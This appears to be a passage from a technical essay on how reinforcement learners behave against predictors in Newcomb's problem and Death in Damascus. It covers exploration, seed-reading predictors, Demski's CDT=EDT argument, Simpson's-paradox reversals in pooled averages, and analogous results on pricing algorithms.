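The result also depends on what the agent is choosing between. If the options are whole policies, the expected utility of each is pM + (1 − p)K, which is highest at p = 1. Neal mentions that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed filling the box with probability p, and that EDT then recommends p = 1 while CDT recommends p = 0. According to the post, its conclusion would fail if agents compared policies this way, but an agent certain of its own policy cannot meaningfully condition on having a different one. An agent avoids this difficulty if it compares policies without first assuming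 which one it follows. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* scores whole policies, and it one-boxes when the policy-reading predictor is accurate enough.

So the two-boxing learner chooses as CDT recommends, and also as EDT recommends to an agent that knows its policy and evaluates single actions. Its choices alone cannot show which of these two descriptions is right, but they do conflict with EDT applied to policies.

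### Death in Damascus

The ratifiable policy is the worst one available in Newcomb's problem but the best in Death in Damascus, a puzzle that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in the 1970s. You are in Damascus and can stay there or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city you will be in tomorrow and will be waiting there. If the prediction is right, you die.

In the version Bell and colleagues analyse, survival is worth 10 and death is worth 0. Death knows your probabilities and chooses his own city with the same probabilities. If x is your probability of going to Aleppo, then Aleppo has an expected reward of 10(1 − x), Damascus has 10x, and the policy has 20x(1 − x). The policy's expected reward peaks at 5, when x = 1/2. The two cities have the same expected reward only at x = 1/2, so that is the only ratifiable policy. Randomising would not help against a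 Death who reads the action. If he were right nine times in ten whichever city you chose, you would survive one time in ten under any policy.

An epsilon-greedy learner with a small ε can't settle on an even mix, because it always gives most of the probability to one city. When ε = 0.1 and it favours Aleppo, going to Aleppo is worth 1 and going to Damascus is worth 9. Its averages eventually reflect this and it switches to favouring Damascus, which reverses the values and eventually makes it switch back. It earns an average of 1.8 a round while ε stays at 0.1, and less if ε shrinks. Its policy never converges, although the share of rounds it spends on each action might.

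A softmax learner can do better, since it splits its choices evenly when the values are equal. But any softmax learner also splits them evenly at a high temperature, so Bell and colleagues changed one payoff to distinguish successful learning from this effect. Meeting Death in Aleppo is now worth 5, so Aleppo's expected reward becomes 10 − 5x, and Damascus's is still 10x. They are equal at x = 2/3, where both are about 6.67, and this is again the best policy and the only ratifiable one.

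To choose Aleppo twice as often as Damascus, a softmax learner must value Aleppo more by about 0.69 times the temperature. This difference approaches zero as the temperature falls, so the learner can become greedy and still randomise, but the temperature has to fall slowly. The experimenters set the temperature in round n to n^(−α) and counted a run as successful if the value of Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 rounds, compared with about 5 for a learner stuck on Aleppo. They ran 20,000 simulations for most values of α and 510,000 for each value they tested between 0.5 and 0.55, where the success curve has a kink. When the temperature fell slowly enough, the learner reliably found the two-to-one policy.

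The exploration rates explain this. At α = 0.3, the temperature in round 100 is about 0.25, and the learner still chooses an action valued 1 lower than the other about one time in 55. At α = 1, the temperature is already 0.01, and the learner will in practice never try that action again, so it won't correct a value that an unlucky early stay in Damascus made too low.

A learner that cools slowly does not always reach a ratifiable policy, even though at least one exists in every Newcomblike decision process whose rewards and next states change smoothly with the policy. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions whose only ratifiable policy takes each action a third of the time. Close to that policy, whichever action is slightly more probable also earns slightly more reward, so a slowly cooling softmax learner drifts away from it. They suspect that the same learner also fails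 at a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent uses the learner's own probabilities and a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds. They have not proved this, but five simulated runs fit the conjecture.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed argued against CDT with a variant of Death in Damascus in which you can pay a small fee to let a coin that Death cannot predict decide where you go. The blog post *Dicing with death* points out that CDT may leave an agent undecided between the cities, so that something else has to break the tie. If Death cannot predict the tie-break either, an undecided agent gets 5 on average without paying, while an agent that follows EDT and pays for the coin gets 5 minus the fee. If Death can predict the tie-break, as Ahmed assumes, the undecided agent always dies. The post doubts that CDT recommends indecision in that case, and suggests that it may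 not recommend anything. A softmax learner's random draw works like the tie-break, so its prospects also depend on whether Death can predict that draw.

### Which predictor would a program face?

Most programs get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a fixed calculation that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. Suppose a learner one-boxes with probability p = 0.9, and the next number in its sequence will make it two-box. A predictor with the learner's code, current action values and seed can run a copy in advance and see it two-box. A predictor without the seed can only work out that p is 0.9. If it runs a copy once with a seed of its own and fills the box when the copy one-boxes, it fills the box with probability p, as in the 10-and-5 example. The same learner would learn to one-box against the first predictor and to two-box against the second.

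Bell and colleagues consider predictors that read the probabilities more realistic for AI systems, because such systems can at least act pseudorandomly, and anyone who knows their code can predict the distribution they draw from. If the exact probabilities are too hard to extract from the code, a predictor can estimate them by running it many times.

In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction for games in which one player can simulate the other's robot. They note that perfect prediction may often be unrealistic because the robot may have a source of randomness that the simulator cannot predict. Their example is a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors with equal probabilities. An opponent who can predict its exact move wins every game, but learning only the probabilities gives no advantage.

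In one of their games, Alice can lend money to Bob's robot, which will either share the profit or steal the loan. If she can predict its exact action, she can refuse whenever it is about to steal. If she can see only its probabilities, she still gains on average by lending to a robot that steals almost one time in six, so Bob has no reason to build a perfectly honest one. A Newcomb predictor that filled the box whenever the probability p of one-boxing exceeded one half could be exploited in the same way. A designer who fixed p at 0.51 would get the million every time and the extra thousand in almost half the rounds.

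Shared randomness also matters when programs play a game by running each other's code. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prove that such programs can sustain a wider range of stable outcomes with a shared source of randomness than without one.

Action-reading predictors are plausible, however. *EigenAI* (2026) reports an experiment in which two machines with the same type of graphics processor ran a language model with fixed seeds on 1,000 prompts. Their outputs matched exactly across 10,000 runs. Different types of processor produced tiny numerical differences.

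These differences can matter because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a language model received the same input 1,000 times, without random sampling, and produced 80 different outputs. In the paper's own experiments, a checker with the same model and seed reproduced more than 98 per cent of the tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds its text. But the checker was given the preceding text before it computed each token, whereas a Newcomb predictor has to forecast the whole text in advance. If each token matched independently with probability 0.98, a passage of 100 tokens would match throughout only about 13 per cent of the time, although two different passages may well end in the same choice.

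A much less accurate predictor can still change what the learner does. Suppose the predictor obtains the seed in a fraction s of the rounds and otherwise runs the copy with a seed of its own. The opaque box is full with probability s + (1 − s)p when the learner one-boxes and (1 − s)p when it two-boxes. The difference is s for every p, so one-boxing has the higher expected reward whenever sM exceeds K. In the 10-and-5 example, the predictor would need the seed in more than half of the rounds. With a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other, it would need the seed in more than one round in a thousand.

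## What exploratory moves teach

A predictor without the learner's random seed can still predict the greedy action, because the learner takes that action in nearly every round. It cannot foresee the occasional exploratory moves, which supply all the learner's new evidence about the action it doesn't favour. So the learner may be comparing an action that the predictor expected with one that it didn't.

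### Why a learner has to explore

An untried action has no average, only the starting value the designer gave it. If that value is too low, a learner that never explores may never correct it.

High starting values help only a little. Suppose both values start at $2,000,000 and the predictor correctly predicts the action actually taken nine times in ten. The learner tries both actions, because every real reward is below $2,000,000 and the first reward completely replaces the starting value. But one time in ten, the box is empty the first time the learner one-boxes. It then values one-boxing at zero, and because two-boxing always pays at least $1,000, it takes both boxes forever.

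Much more sophisticated agents can get stuck in the same way. Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that can take either 5 or 10 and wants as much as possible. It uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including some about what the agent's own code will do, by running a market in which small programs place bets. Suppose one rich trader bets that taking the 10 would turn out worse than taking the 5. Its bets count only if the agent takes the 10. The agent relies on the market's probabilities and takes the 5, so the trader loses nothing and can place the same bets next round.

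Exploration breaks the deadlock. If the agent sometimes takes the 10 regardless of the market's prediction, the trader has to pay up, and the agent learns to take the 10 in all but a small share of rounds. But a random action can be disastrous. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT Part 1*, a 2018 post, the researcher Abram Demski imagines doors in a certain shade of red that may conceal monsters able to destroy the universe. The agent can't tell from outside whether they do. It will eventually open such a door if it keeps exploring, but if it refuses to explore, it may never find out that the doors are harmless.

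### Foreseen and unforeseen departures

Garrabrant considers another drawback more serious. An agent that explores can take the same action either because it has the highest value or because a random draw selected it. The predictor may foresee the action in one case but not the other.

To see how much this matters, suppose the predictor always knows the greedy action and foresees an exploratory departure from it with probability c. It never expects a departure that doesn't happen. Each average below covers a stretch of rounds in which the greedy action stays the same. (A plain average over the learner's whole life would mix such stretches, which complicates what happens after a switch.)

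If one-boxing is greedy, an ordinary round pays $1,000,000. An exploratory two-boxing always collects the visible $1,000, and it also collects the million if the predictor failed to foresee it. Its average is

K + (1 − c)M = $1,000 + (1 − c) × $1,000,000.

This is more than $1,000,000 only if cM is less than K, which means that c is below 0.001.

If two-boxing is the greedy action, an ordinary round pays $1,000. An exploratory one-boxing choice wins the million only if the predictor foresaw it, so it pays cM on average, which is more than $1,000 only if c is above 0.001. One-boxing is therefore ahead by cM − K, with the same threshold, whichever action the learner currently prefers.

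| Chance of foreseeing a departure, c | One-boxing greedy: average for one-boxing | One-boxing greedy: average for two-boxing | Two-boxing greedy: average for one-boxing | Two-boxing greedy: average for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $991,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

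At c = 0, a learner whose greedy action is one-boxing earns $1,001,000 when it explores two-boxing, which is more than it could ever earn with two-boxing as its greedy action. If it makes two-boxing its greedy action because of that payoff, the predictor expects this and the reward drops to $1,000. Exploratory one-boxing then earns nothing because the box is empty, so the learner's new averages still favor two-boxing. At c = 1, the predictor predicts exploratory moves as well as greedy ones, so exploring shows the learner what each action would earn as its greedy action.

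The exploration rate doesn't appear in any of these formulas. If the learner departs from its greedy action in one round in a hundred, a predictor with c = 0 is right 99 per cent of the time. Someone who knew only that figure would calculate evidential values of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. But all the errors fall in the exploratory rounds. While one-boxing is the greedy action, the predictor is right about every one-boxing and wrong about every two-boxing, so its accuracies for the two actions add up to 1. In general they add up to 1 + c, and one-boxing has the higher average payoff only if that sum exceeds 1.001.

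At low values of c, the learner still conditions on its actions. While one-boxing is the greedy choice, it two-boxes only when it explores, so its average payoff for two-boxing combines the effect of the action with the effect of surprise.

Garrabrant's own example has c = 0. His agent gets a small reward for taking the 10 and a much larger one if the predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor knows only as much as the agent does, so it cannot tell when the agent will explore. Taking the 10 therefore always looks slightly better, and the agent ends up taking it almost every time and missing the larger reward. He argues that the same thing happens in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate the agent. If the agent starts out cooperating, its random defections don't coincide with any change in the opponent's behaviour, so they earn more than cooperating does and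 the agent learns to defect.

A predictor with c = 0 can still be powerful. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* considers a very strong opponent that can simulate which action the agent will value most but not the exploration steps. Although this opponent predicts the greedy action very well, a frequency learner facing it would not learn to one-box.

### Exploration as a randomised experiment

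In a randomised medical trial, a coin toss decides who gets the drug. Healthy and sick patients are about equally common in both groups, so the difference in their average outcomes measures the drug's effect. If a coin decided who smoked, carriers of Sjölander's gene would be as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and comparing the two groups would show the effect of smoking itself.

An exploratory move can do the same for the boxes. Suppose a switch ordinarily determines the learner's action during a training period, instead of the learner's averages. The switch points to each action in half the rounds. The predictor can see the switch and fills the opaque box whenever it points to one-boxing. In one round in ten, the learner ignores the switch and chooses by tossing a fair coin, which the predictor cannot foresee.

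Over all rounds, the box is full in 95 per cent of those in which the learner one-boxes and 5 per cent of those in which it two-boxes, so one-boxing averages $950,000 and two-boxing averages $51,000. In the coin-toss rounds alone, the box is full half the time however the coin lands, so the averages are $500,000 and $501,000. These are the values that CDT computes, fM and fM + K, with f = 0.5. A designer could produce a one-boxer or a two-boxer from the same history by having the learner average over every round or only over the coin-toss rounds.

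The second pair of averages estimates E[R | do(a)] because the coin is independent of everything else that affects the reward, including the forecast. It is not enough for the coin to be random from the learner's point of view. If the predictor foresaw every toss, the coin-toss rounds would average $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, and an experimenter who treated those averages as causal estimates would wrongly conclude that taking one box causes it to be filled. A medical trial fails in a similar way when a doctor sees the allocation list in advance and steers healthier patients towards the drug.

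### Exploring in a way that others can foresee

In *Predictable Exploration*, a 2017 post, Demski argues that ordinary exploration shows an agent only what happens when it takes an action unpredictably. If the reward depends on what others expect the agent to do, as in Newcomb's problem, the agent needs to know what happens when it takes the action predictably. He therefore first suggests exploring with a pseudorandom source that is very easy to predict, whereas most experimenters want an unpredictable one. In terms of the calculation above, the agent deliberately raises c towards 1.

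He raises two objections himself. One is that the agent may also be able to predict its exploratory moves. His agents use logical inductors and evaluate each action by its expected reward conditional on taking it. If such an agent knows that it is about to two-box, its expected reward conditional on one-boxing may be undefined or unreliable. This is hardly a problem for a frequency learner, which never assigns a probability to its own next action and only records the reward it receives.

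The other objection applies to frequency learners too. In a game, an opponent who can foresee the agent's move may exploit it. Suppose a repair robot's partner knows what the robot will do and responds in its own interest. The partner leaves its own leak alone in either case. The robot therefore gets −4,000 if it repairs and −3,000 if it refuses, so it learns to refuse, although both robots would get −2,000 if both repaired. In a comment on the post, Demski adds that predictable exploration over actions cannot reveal when a random mix would be best. In Death in Damascus, for example, a foreseen trip to either city ends in death, so the agent cannot learn from these trips that an even mix could be worth 5.

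To answer the second objection, he proposes exploring over policies. In a game where both players move at once, a policy in his sense is a rule that turns a prediction of the other player's move into a probability for one's own. His example, NicerBot, cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from the other player. The robots' payoffs show why this might work. A robot that repairs with probability q, while its partner repairs with probability s, gets

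−3,000 + 2,000s − 1,000q

on average. If s stays fixed, repairing only costs it money. But if the partner copies q, the average becomes −3,000 + 1,000q, and the robot does best by always repairing. The slight extra generosity ensures that two NicerBots end up cooperating with each other instead of both waiting at zero.

An agent that explored in this way would occasionally become NicerBot. The other player would see this and cooperate, so the agent would learn that being NicerBot gets better results and start doing it in ordinary rounds. Demski points out problems with this account. Agents built on logical inductors that explore in the usual way would defect against NicerBot, for the reason Garrabrant gives. A very shrewd opponent would also defect, holding out for a version of the agent that cooperates far more often than the opponent does. Such an opponent would in effect train the agent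 by choosing which policies to reward.

To address the objection about self-prediction, he suggests deciding in two stages. The agent first reasons briefly and chooses a policy, with some exploration. It then reasons for much longer and applies that policy to what it has learned. The early stage cannot predict its own exploration, but other agents that think for longer can. He calls the scheme "hackish", and it depends on the first stage reasoning well enough to be trusted to choose the policy.

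### The assumption that the draw has no other cause

Demski was working on these problems as part of a larger argument, which he summarizes in *CDT=EDT?*. He writes there that the argument began in mid-2017, when he started to doubt that decision theory needs causality at all. He came to think that CDT and EDT are the same theory in the cases that matter most.

The argument in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT Part 1* makes four assumptions. The first is that CDT and EDT work from the same network of causes and probabilities. The second is that every action has at least some small probability, and the third is that the agent knows the probabilities it has chosen. The fourth, which the paper calls implementability, is that the action has no cause except the decision to randomise with those probabilities.

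A predictor that reads only the probability p satisfies implementability, so an agent that knows its own p should two-box under both theories.

Now suppose the predictor sometimes obtains the seed. The seed determines the draw and also informs the forecast, so the action is evidence about the forecast even when p is known. When c is above 0.001, EDT recommends one-boxing. CDT as most philosophers understand it still recommends two-boxing, because today's draw cannot change what the predictor did yesterday.

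Demski calls implementability the "shakiest" of the four assumptions and agrees that it is easy to invent problems that violate it. He defends it by arguing that such problems usually get the causal structure wrong. An agent that learns about its situation by experiment will find that the forecast changes with its random moves, as an effect would, so he proposes to count the forecast as an effect of the action. CDT then also recommends one-boxing, so the two theories agree again.

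That agreement depends on the version of CDT Demski has in mind, in which an action's effects include whatever follows from it logically, such as the output of a copy of the agent's program. A two-boxer like Neal, who holds that nothing the agent does now can affect the boxes, would not call this causation. A commenter on the post also objects that two distant copies of a deterministic agent, given the same information, will choose the same action, but the two choices cannot each be an effect of the other. Demski replies that an agent should think of itself as controlling its perfect copy in this logical sense.

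The assumption that every action has some probability matters mainly for EDT, since an expectation conditional on an impossible action is undefined. In the 2018 post, Demski replaces this assumption with an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, which defines the value of an action the agent never takes as the limit of its values for a series of agents that explore less and less. An agent that already understands the choice between 5 and 10 can then take the 10 without ever trying the 5. This doesn't help a frequency learner, which can learn only from its own record.

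### Why Demski abandoned the argument

Demski first became less confident because of a puzzle called XOR Blackmail. In a note added to *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT*, he explains that the post's framework cannot represent this puzzle. In the puzzle, a disaster that costs $1,000,000 strikes in one round out of a hundred. A blackmailer can foresee both the disaster and the agent's response, and sends a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster has struck, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter.

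Suppose the blackmailer foresees exploratory responses too. Then the learner loses only $1,000 whenever it gets a letter and pays, because there has been no disaster, and $1,000,000 whenever it gets a letter and refuses, because the disaster has struck. Its averages therefore strongly favour paying. Yet an agent that always pays loses $10,990 a round on average, while one that never pays loses $10,000. Both suffer the disaster in one round out of a hundred, but the agent that always pays also loses $1,000 in each of the other 99.

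To an agent that learns by experiment, paying seems to prevent the disaster. Demski had expected to accept that if experiments could not reveal a causal relationship, there was probably no good account of one. But the ordinary view that paying prevents nothing seemed to him to have some basis, though he couldn't say where it came from.

By his own account the doubt did not last, and he was still defending the argument in 2018. He gave it up in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a post from January 2019, after noticing that each of his arguments relied on every action having a probability above zero. He turned to an approach in which the agent allows that it may be inside the predictor's simulation, but later withdrew his support for that too. The case that changed his mind was Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor that shows a full box only to an agent who will leave the other box.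 An agent facing this predictor never takes both boxes after seeing the full one, even as an exploratory move, so it can assign any value to doing so and exploration will never correct that value.

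## Averages pooled over a changing policy

If the predictor reads the learner's policy, two-boxing pays more than one-boxing under any fixed policy. A learner whose averages always reflect its current policy therefore ends up two-boxing, as CDT recommends. But a plain average gives a reward from round 3 the same weight as one from round 3,000, even if the learner nearly always one-boxed at the start and hardly ever does now. One-boxing can then have the higher overall average, even though two-boxing paid more in each period.

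### Two blocks of a thousand rounds

With the 10-and-5 payoffs, one-boxing yields an average reward of 10p and two-boxing yields 10p + 5. Suppose the learner plays 1,000 rounds with p = 0.9 and then 1,000 rounds with p = 0.1, and its results match the expected rewards exactly.

| | Times it one-boxed | Average for one-boxing | Times it two-boxed | Average for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 rounds, p = 0.9 | 900 | 9 | 100 | 14 |
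| Next 1,000 rounds, p = 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 900 | 6 |
| All 2,000 rounds | 1,000 | 8.2 | 1,000 | 6.8 |

Two-boxing has a higher average payoff than one-boxing by 5 in each block, but a lower one by 1.4 when the blocks are pooled. This happens because 90% of the one-boxing rounds come from the first block, when the opaque box was usually full, and 90% of the two-boxing rounds come from the second, when it was usually empty.

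This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) illustrates it with a medical treatment. Half of the patients recover whether or not they are treated. But the treatment does better among men (8 of 13 recover, against 4 of 7 without it) and also among women (12 of 27, against 2 of 5). Each overall rate is an average of the men's and women's rates, weighted by their shares of the group. Men recover more often than women with or without the treatment, and they make up a larger share of the untreated group, which raises its overall rate to that of the treated group.

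No reversal can occur if the subgroups are uncorrelated with the treatment, for example if doctors treat men and women at the same rate. The learner's blocks are strongly correlated with its actions, because p determines how often it takes one box. Against this predictor, p also determines how often the box is full.

Ordinary bandit learners can show the same reversal without any predictor. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes a marketing experiment in which an algorithm chose between two messages, A and B, and showed each more often the more likely it seemed to be the better one. After the eighth day most visitors saw A, which had the higher running average, even though B had done better on most days. Response rates in such experiments vary from day to day, so a message gets a higher average if the algorithm happens to show it mostly on good days.

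This reversal is an error for the marketer, because the choice of message doesn't make a day good or bad, but in Newcomb's problem the learner's policy does have that effect on the rounds.

### How much the policy has to vary

Let m be the average of p over the learner's whole history and Var(p) its variance. Rounds with a high p contribute more one-boxing and rounds with a low p contribute more two-boxing. The average value of p is therefore

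E[p²]/m = m + Var(p)/m

in the rounds where the learner one-boxed, and

E[p(1 − p)]/(1 − m) = m − Var(p)/(1 − m)

in the rounds where it two-boxed. Because the box is full with probability p, these are also the proportions of full boxes it found. If a full opaque box holds M and the visible box holds K, the pooled averages are

one-boxing: M · [m + Var(p)/m]

two-boxing: M · [m − Var(p)/(1 − m)] + K.

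Subtracting the second from the first gives M · Var(p)/(m(1 − m)) − K, so one-boxing has the better pooled average when

Var(p) / (m(1 − m)) > K/M.

In the two-block example, m is 0.5 and p is always 0.4 away from it, so the variance is 0.16 and the ratio on the left is 0.64. This exceeds the threshold K/M, which is 5/10 = 0.5, so one-boxing leads by 10 × 0.64 − 5 = 1.4, as in the table.

The ratio is the correlation between taking one box and finding the opaque box full. It is 0 if the policy never changes, and two-boxing then averages K more than one-boxing. It reaches its maximum of 1 if p is always either 0 or 1. A predictor that knows p then also knows the action, so one-boxing averages M and two-boxing averages K, as they would if the predictor read the action perfectly. Between these extremes, the predictor's accuracies for the two actions over the whole history, r₁ and r₂, add up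 to 1 plus the ratio.

With the standard payoffs, the threshold is only 0.001. A history divided equally between p = 0.48 and p = 0.52 has a ratio of 0.0016, so one-boxing has the higher average. EDT likewise recommended one-boxing to an agent that was unsure which of these two probabilities was its own. The learner's record mixes rounds played with both probabilities without labelling them by probability, so it reproduces that agent's uncertainty.

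A policy can also change gradually. If a softmax learner's p has spent equal time at every value from 0 to 1, then m is 0.5, the variance is 1/12 and the ratio is 1/3. Two-boxing would have the higher average with the 10-and-5 payoffs, but one-boxing would have the higher average by more than $330,000 with the standard payoffs.

A predictor that reads the policy imperfectly weakens the effect. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* uses a predictor with accuracy α between 0.5 and 1, which fills the box with probability (2α − 1)p + (1 − α). A change in p then changes the chance of a full box by only 2α − 1 times as much, so K/M must be compared with the ratio multiplied by 2α − 1. The payoffs are $10 and $1, so the threshold K/M is 0.1. The paper's agent, which compares whole policies, one-boxes when α exceeds 0.55. For a frequency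 learner with the two-block history above, one-boxing has the higher average only if α exceeds about 0.58.

### Settling on two boxes or hovering

So far the policies have been given in advance, but a learner's averages also determine its next policy. Consider an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1. Let h be the share of its past rounds in which one-boxing was the greedy action. Then p was 0.9 in a share h of the rounds and 0.1 in the rest, so

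m = 0.1 + 0.8h

Var(p) = 0.64h(1 − h)

m(1 − m) = 0.09 + Var(p).

With the 10-and-5 payoffs, one-boxing has the higher average payoff when the ratio exceeds one half, which happens when Var(p) exceeds 0.09. This holds when h is between about 0.17 and 0.83.

| Share of past rounds with one-boxing greedy, h | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing | Action the learner now favours |
|---|---|---|---|
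| 0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | Two-boxing |
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 6.1 | Two-boxing |
| 0.17 | 6.2 | 6.2 | Tie |
| 0.50 | 8.2 | 6.8 | One-boxing |
| 0.83 | 8.8 | 8.8 | Tie |
| 1 | 9.0 | 14.0 | Two-boxing |

If h is below about 0.17, the learner favours two-boxing, which lowers h further, and the learner settles on two-boxing. If h is between 0.17 and 0.83, the learner favours one-boxing, so h rises. Above 0.83, it favours two-boxing again, so h falls. In expectation, then, h ends up hovering around 0.83 for every learner that starts above 0.17.

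For example, suppose one-boxing has been the greedy choice for 1,000 rounds. One-boxing now averages 9 and two-boxing 14, so the learner switches to two-boxing. The box is then usually empty, and two-boxing yields about 6 a round. The two-boxing average falls quickly because it rests on only about 100 earlier rounds. The one-boxing average hardly moves because it rests on 900, and the learner now one-boxes in only one round in ten. After about 204 rounds the two averages meet at 8.8 and the learner returns to one-boxing. Its exploratory two-boxing then yields 14 again, which raises the two-boxing average until the learner switches again.

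A hovering learner one-boxes in about 76 per cent of all rounds and earns about 8.8 a round, while a learner that has settled on two-boxing earns 5.5. These figures come from calculating expected rewards from the definitions of the learner and the predictor, not from a published result. In the first few rounds, luck can easily carry a learner across the dividing line in either direction. Later, each new reward changes the averages less, so a crossing becomes increasingly unlikely.

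Hovering is possible only if the learner takes the non-greedy action with a probability e below about 0.146. The ratio can't exceed (1 − 2e)², which it reaches when each action has been greedy half the time. At e = 0.15 this maximum is 0.49, so two-boxing has the higher average whatever the history.

With the standard payoffs, the dividing line is a share of about 0.00014, or one round in 7,100, and the learner hovers with one-boxing as its greedy action 99.99 per cent of the time. A learner that starts by two-boxing has averages near $100,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. The standard deviation of a single reward is $300,000, so chance alone will very probably put one-boxing ahead at some point, and a few rounds of one-boxing are enough to cross the line. Most such learners would end up one-boxing in about 90 per cent of rounds, as they would against an accurate action-reading predictor.

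### Two pricing algorithms that predict each other

The closest published analogue comes from economics, where researchers worry that pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyses two epsilon-greedy Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player has $2 and may put it into a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 before the players divide it equally. Keeping the money earns a player 2 − g more than investing it, whatever the partner does, and a partner's investment adds g to the player's payoff. These amounts correspond to K and M respectively.

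Banchio and Mantegazza assume that the learners start with identical action values and approximate their learning by a continuous process, in which the values stay identical. Each learner's partner is then always as likely to cooperate as the learner is, like a predictor that reads the learner's policy. They prove that, if exploration is rare enough, the learners either settle on defection or reach a state in which both actions have the same value and each learner divides its time between them. When g is 4/3, K/M is one half, as in the 10-and-5 example. With a 0.1 chance of the other action and no weight on future rewards, their formula gives a cooperation share of 83 per cent. Their limit on exploration is also 14.6 per cent.

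Their learners use a constant learning rate, so they gradually forget old rewards. Forgetting does not prevent the hovering, because an action's value changes only when the learner takes that action. While both learners are defecting, they rarely cooperate, so the value of cooperation stays close to the reward mutual cooperation used to give. The value of defection drops almost at once. In simulations with g = 1.8, this produced cycles of cooperation interrupted by short spells of defection.

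Later work casts doubt on how long two separate learners can sustain this. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, point out that in practice each learner updates on the rewards it happens to receive, so the two learners' values drift apart. In one of their simulations, with very rare exploration and a low learning rate, the players eventually settled on defection even though its reward was only 7 per cent higher. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports a more direct test. Two learners alternated between cooperation and defection for 100,000 rounds while they updated simultaneously. When the experimenters made the updates fully asynchronous, the action values fell steadily and the learners failed to return to mutual cooperation.

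This breakdown doesn't carry over to Newcomb's problem. The two algorithms match only as long as their separate histories happen to keep their action values alike. A policy-reading predictor has no action values that could drift, and by definition it reads the learner's current probabilities.

### What the convergence theorems allow

Bell and colleagues' theorem that a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy does not rule out a learner that mostly one-boxes. The theorem applies only if the policy converges, and the hovering learner's policy never does, since p keeps jumping between 0.9 and 0.1. The share of rounds in which it takes each action can still converge. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) similarly argue in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* that if pricing algorithms keep exploring at a constant rate, one should measure how much of the time they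 cooperate instead of asking where they settle.

Bell and colleagues prove three theorems about such long-run frequencies (Theorems 7 to 9). All three assume that exploration fades to zero, so they do not strictly cover a learner that explores at a constant rate of 0.1.

According to Theorem 7, if the frequencies converge, every action that keeps a positive share must yield the same reward when the learner always takes it. In the 10-and-5 example, always one-boxing yields 10 and always two-boxing yields 5, so the frequency of one-boxing, if it converges, must tend to 0 or 1. The calculation for the hovering learner agrees with this. As the chance of an exploratory move falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001, the share at which the learner hovers rises from 83 to 99 to 99.9 per cent.

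The same theorem shows that frequencies can't always make up for a policy that fails to converge. In the version of Death in Damascus where meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. But always going to Aleppo earns a reward of 5 and always staying in Damascus earns nothing, so an epsilon-greedy learner with fading exploration cannot approach that mix even as a long-run frequency.

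Theorem 8 adds a condition for a mix of actions to last. Whenever the learner mostly takes one action in the mix, some other action must give at least as high a reward. Otherwise the learner would eventually settle on the first action permanently. The original Death in Damascus satisfies both conditions, because a learner that always goes to one city gets a reward of 0 there and would get 10 in the other.

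Theorem 9 concerns an action that the learner keeps exploring but takes in a vanishing share of rounds. If the exploration isn't concentrated in unusual periods, then either the action yields no more than the usual reward when the learner explores it during at least one of its main policies, or it yields less than that reward when the learner takes it all the time. Two-boxing meets the second condition. It yields 15 as an exploratory departure from one-boxing, against the usual 10, but only 5 when the learner two-boxes all the time. A learner may therefore one-box in almost every round, with occasional spells of two-boxing that keep the average reward for two-boxing down. The theorem also permits almost permanent two-boxing, since exploratory one-boxing then yields nothing. The theorem gives conditions that any limit must meet, but it doesn't prove that a learner will reach either of these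 limits.

In some problems the frequencies may not converge. Bell and colleagues also tried an epsilon-greedy learner that used plain averages and explored with probability 0.01. It played the rock-paper-scissors game in which the opponent uses the same probabilities as the learner, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10. In all five runs the learner moved back and forth between the actions, and the cycles grew longer as the record grew. If the learner has mostly played rock, so has its opponent, and paper has won whenever the learner explored it. Paper then becomes the greedy action, the opponent switches to paper too, and scissors starts to win.

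The heavy penalty for losing probably explains the lengthening. While rock is the greedy action, each exploratory play of scissors is likely to lose 10, and cancelling that loss takes ten later wins. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the frequencies never converge in this game.

### Averages within a constant policy

One-boxing has the advantage in the pooled averages only because the learner's policy changes. If the learner started new averages whenever its greedy action changed, and compared them only after enough rounds to make them reliable, each set would reflect a single policy. The learner would then settle on two-boxing, as CDT recommends, even with the same rewards and predictor.

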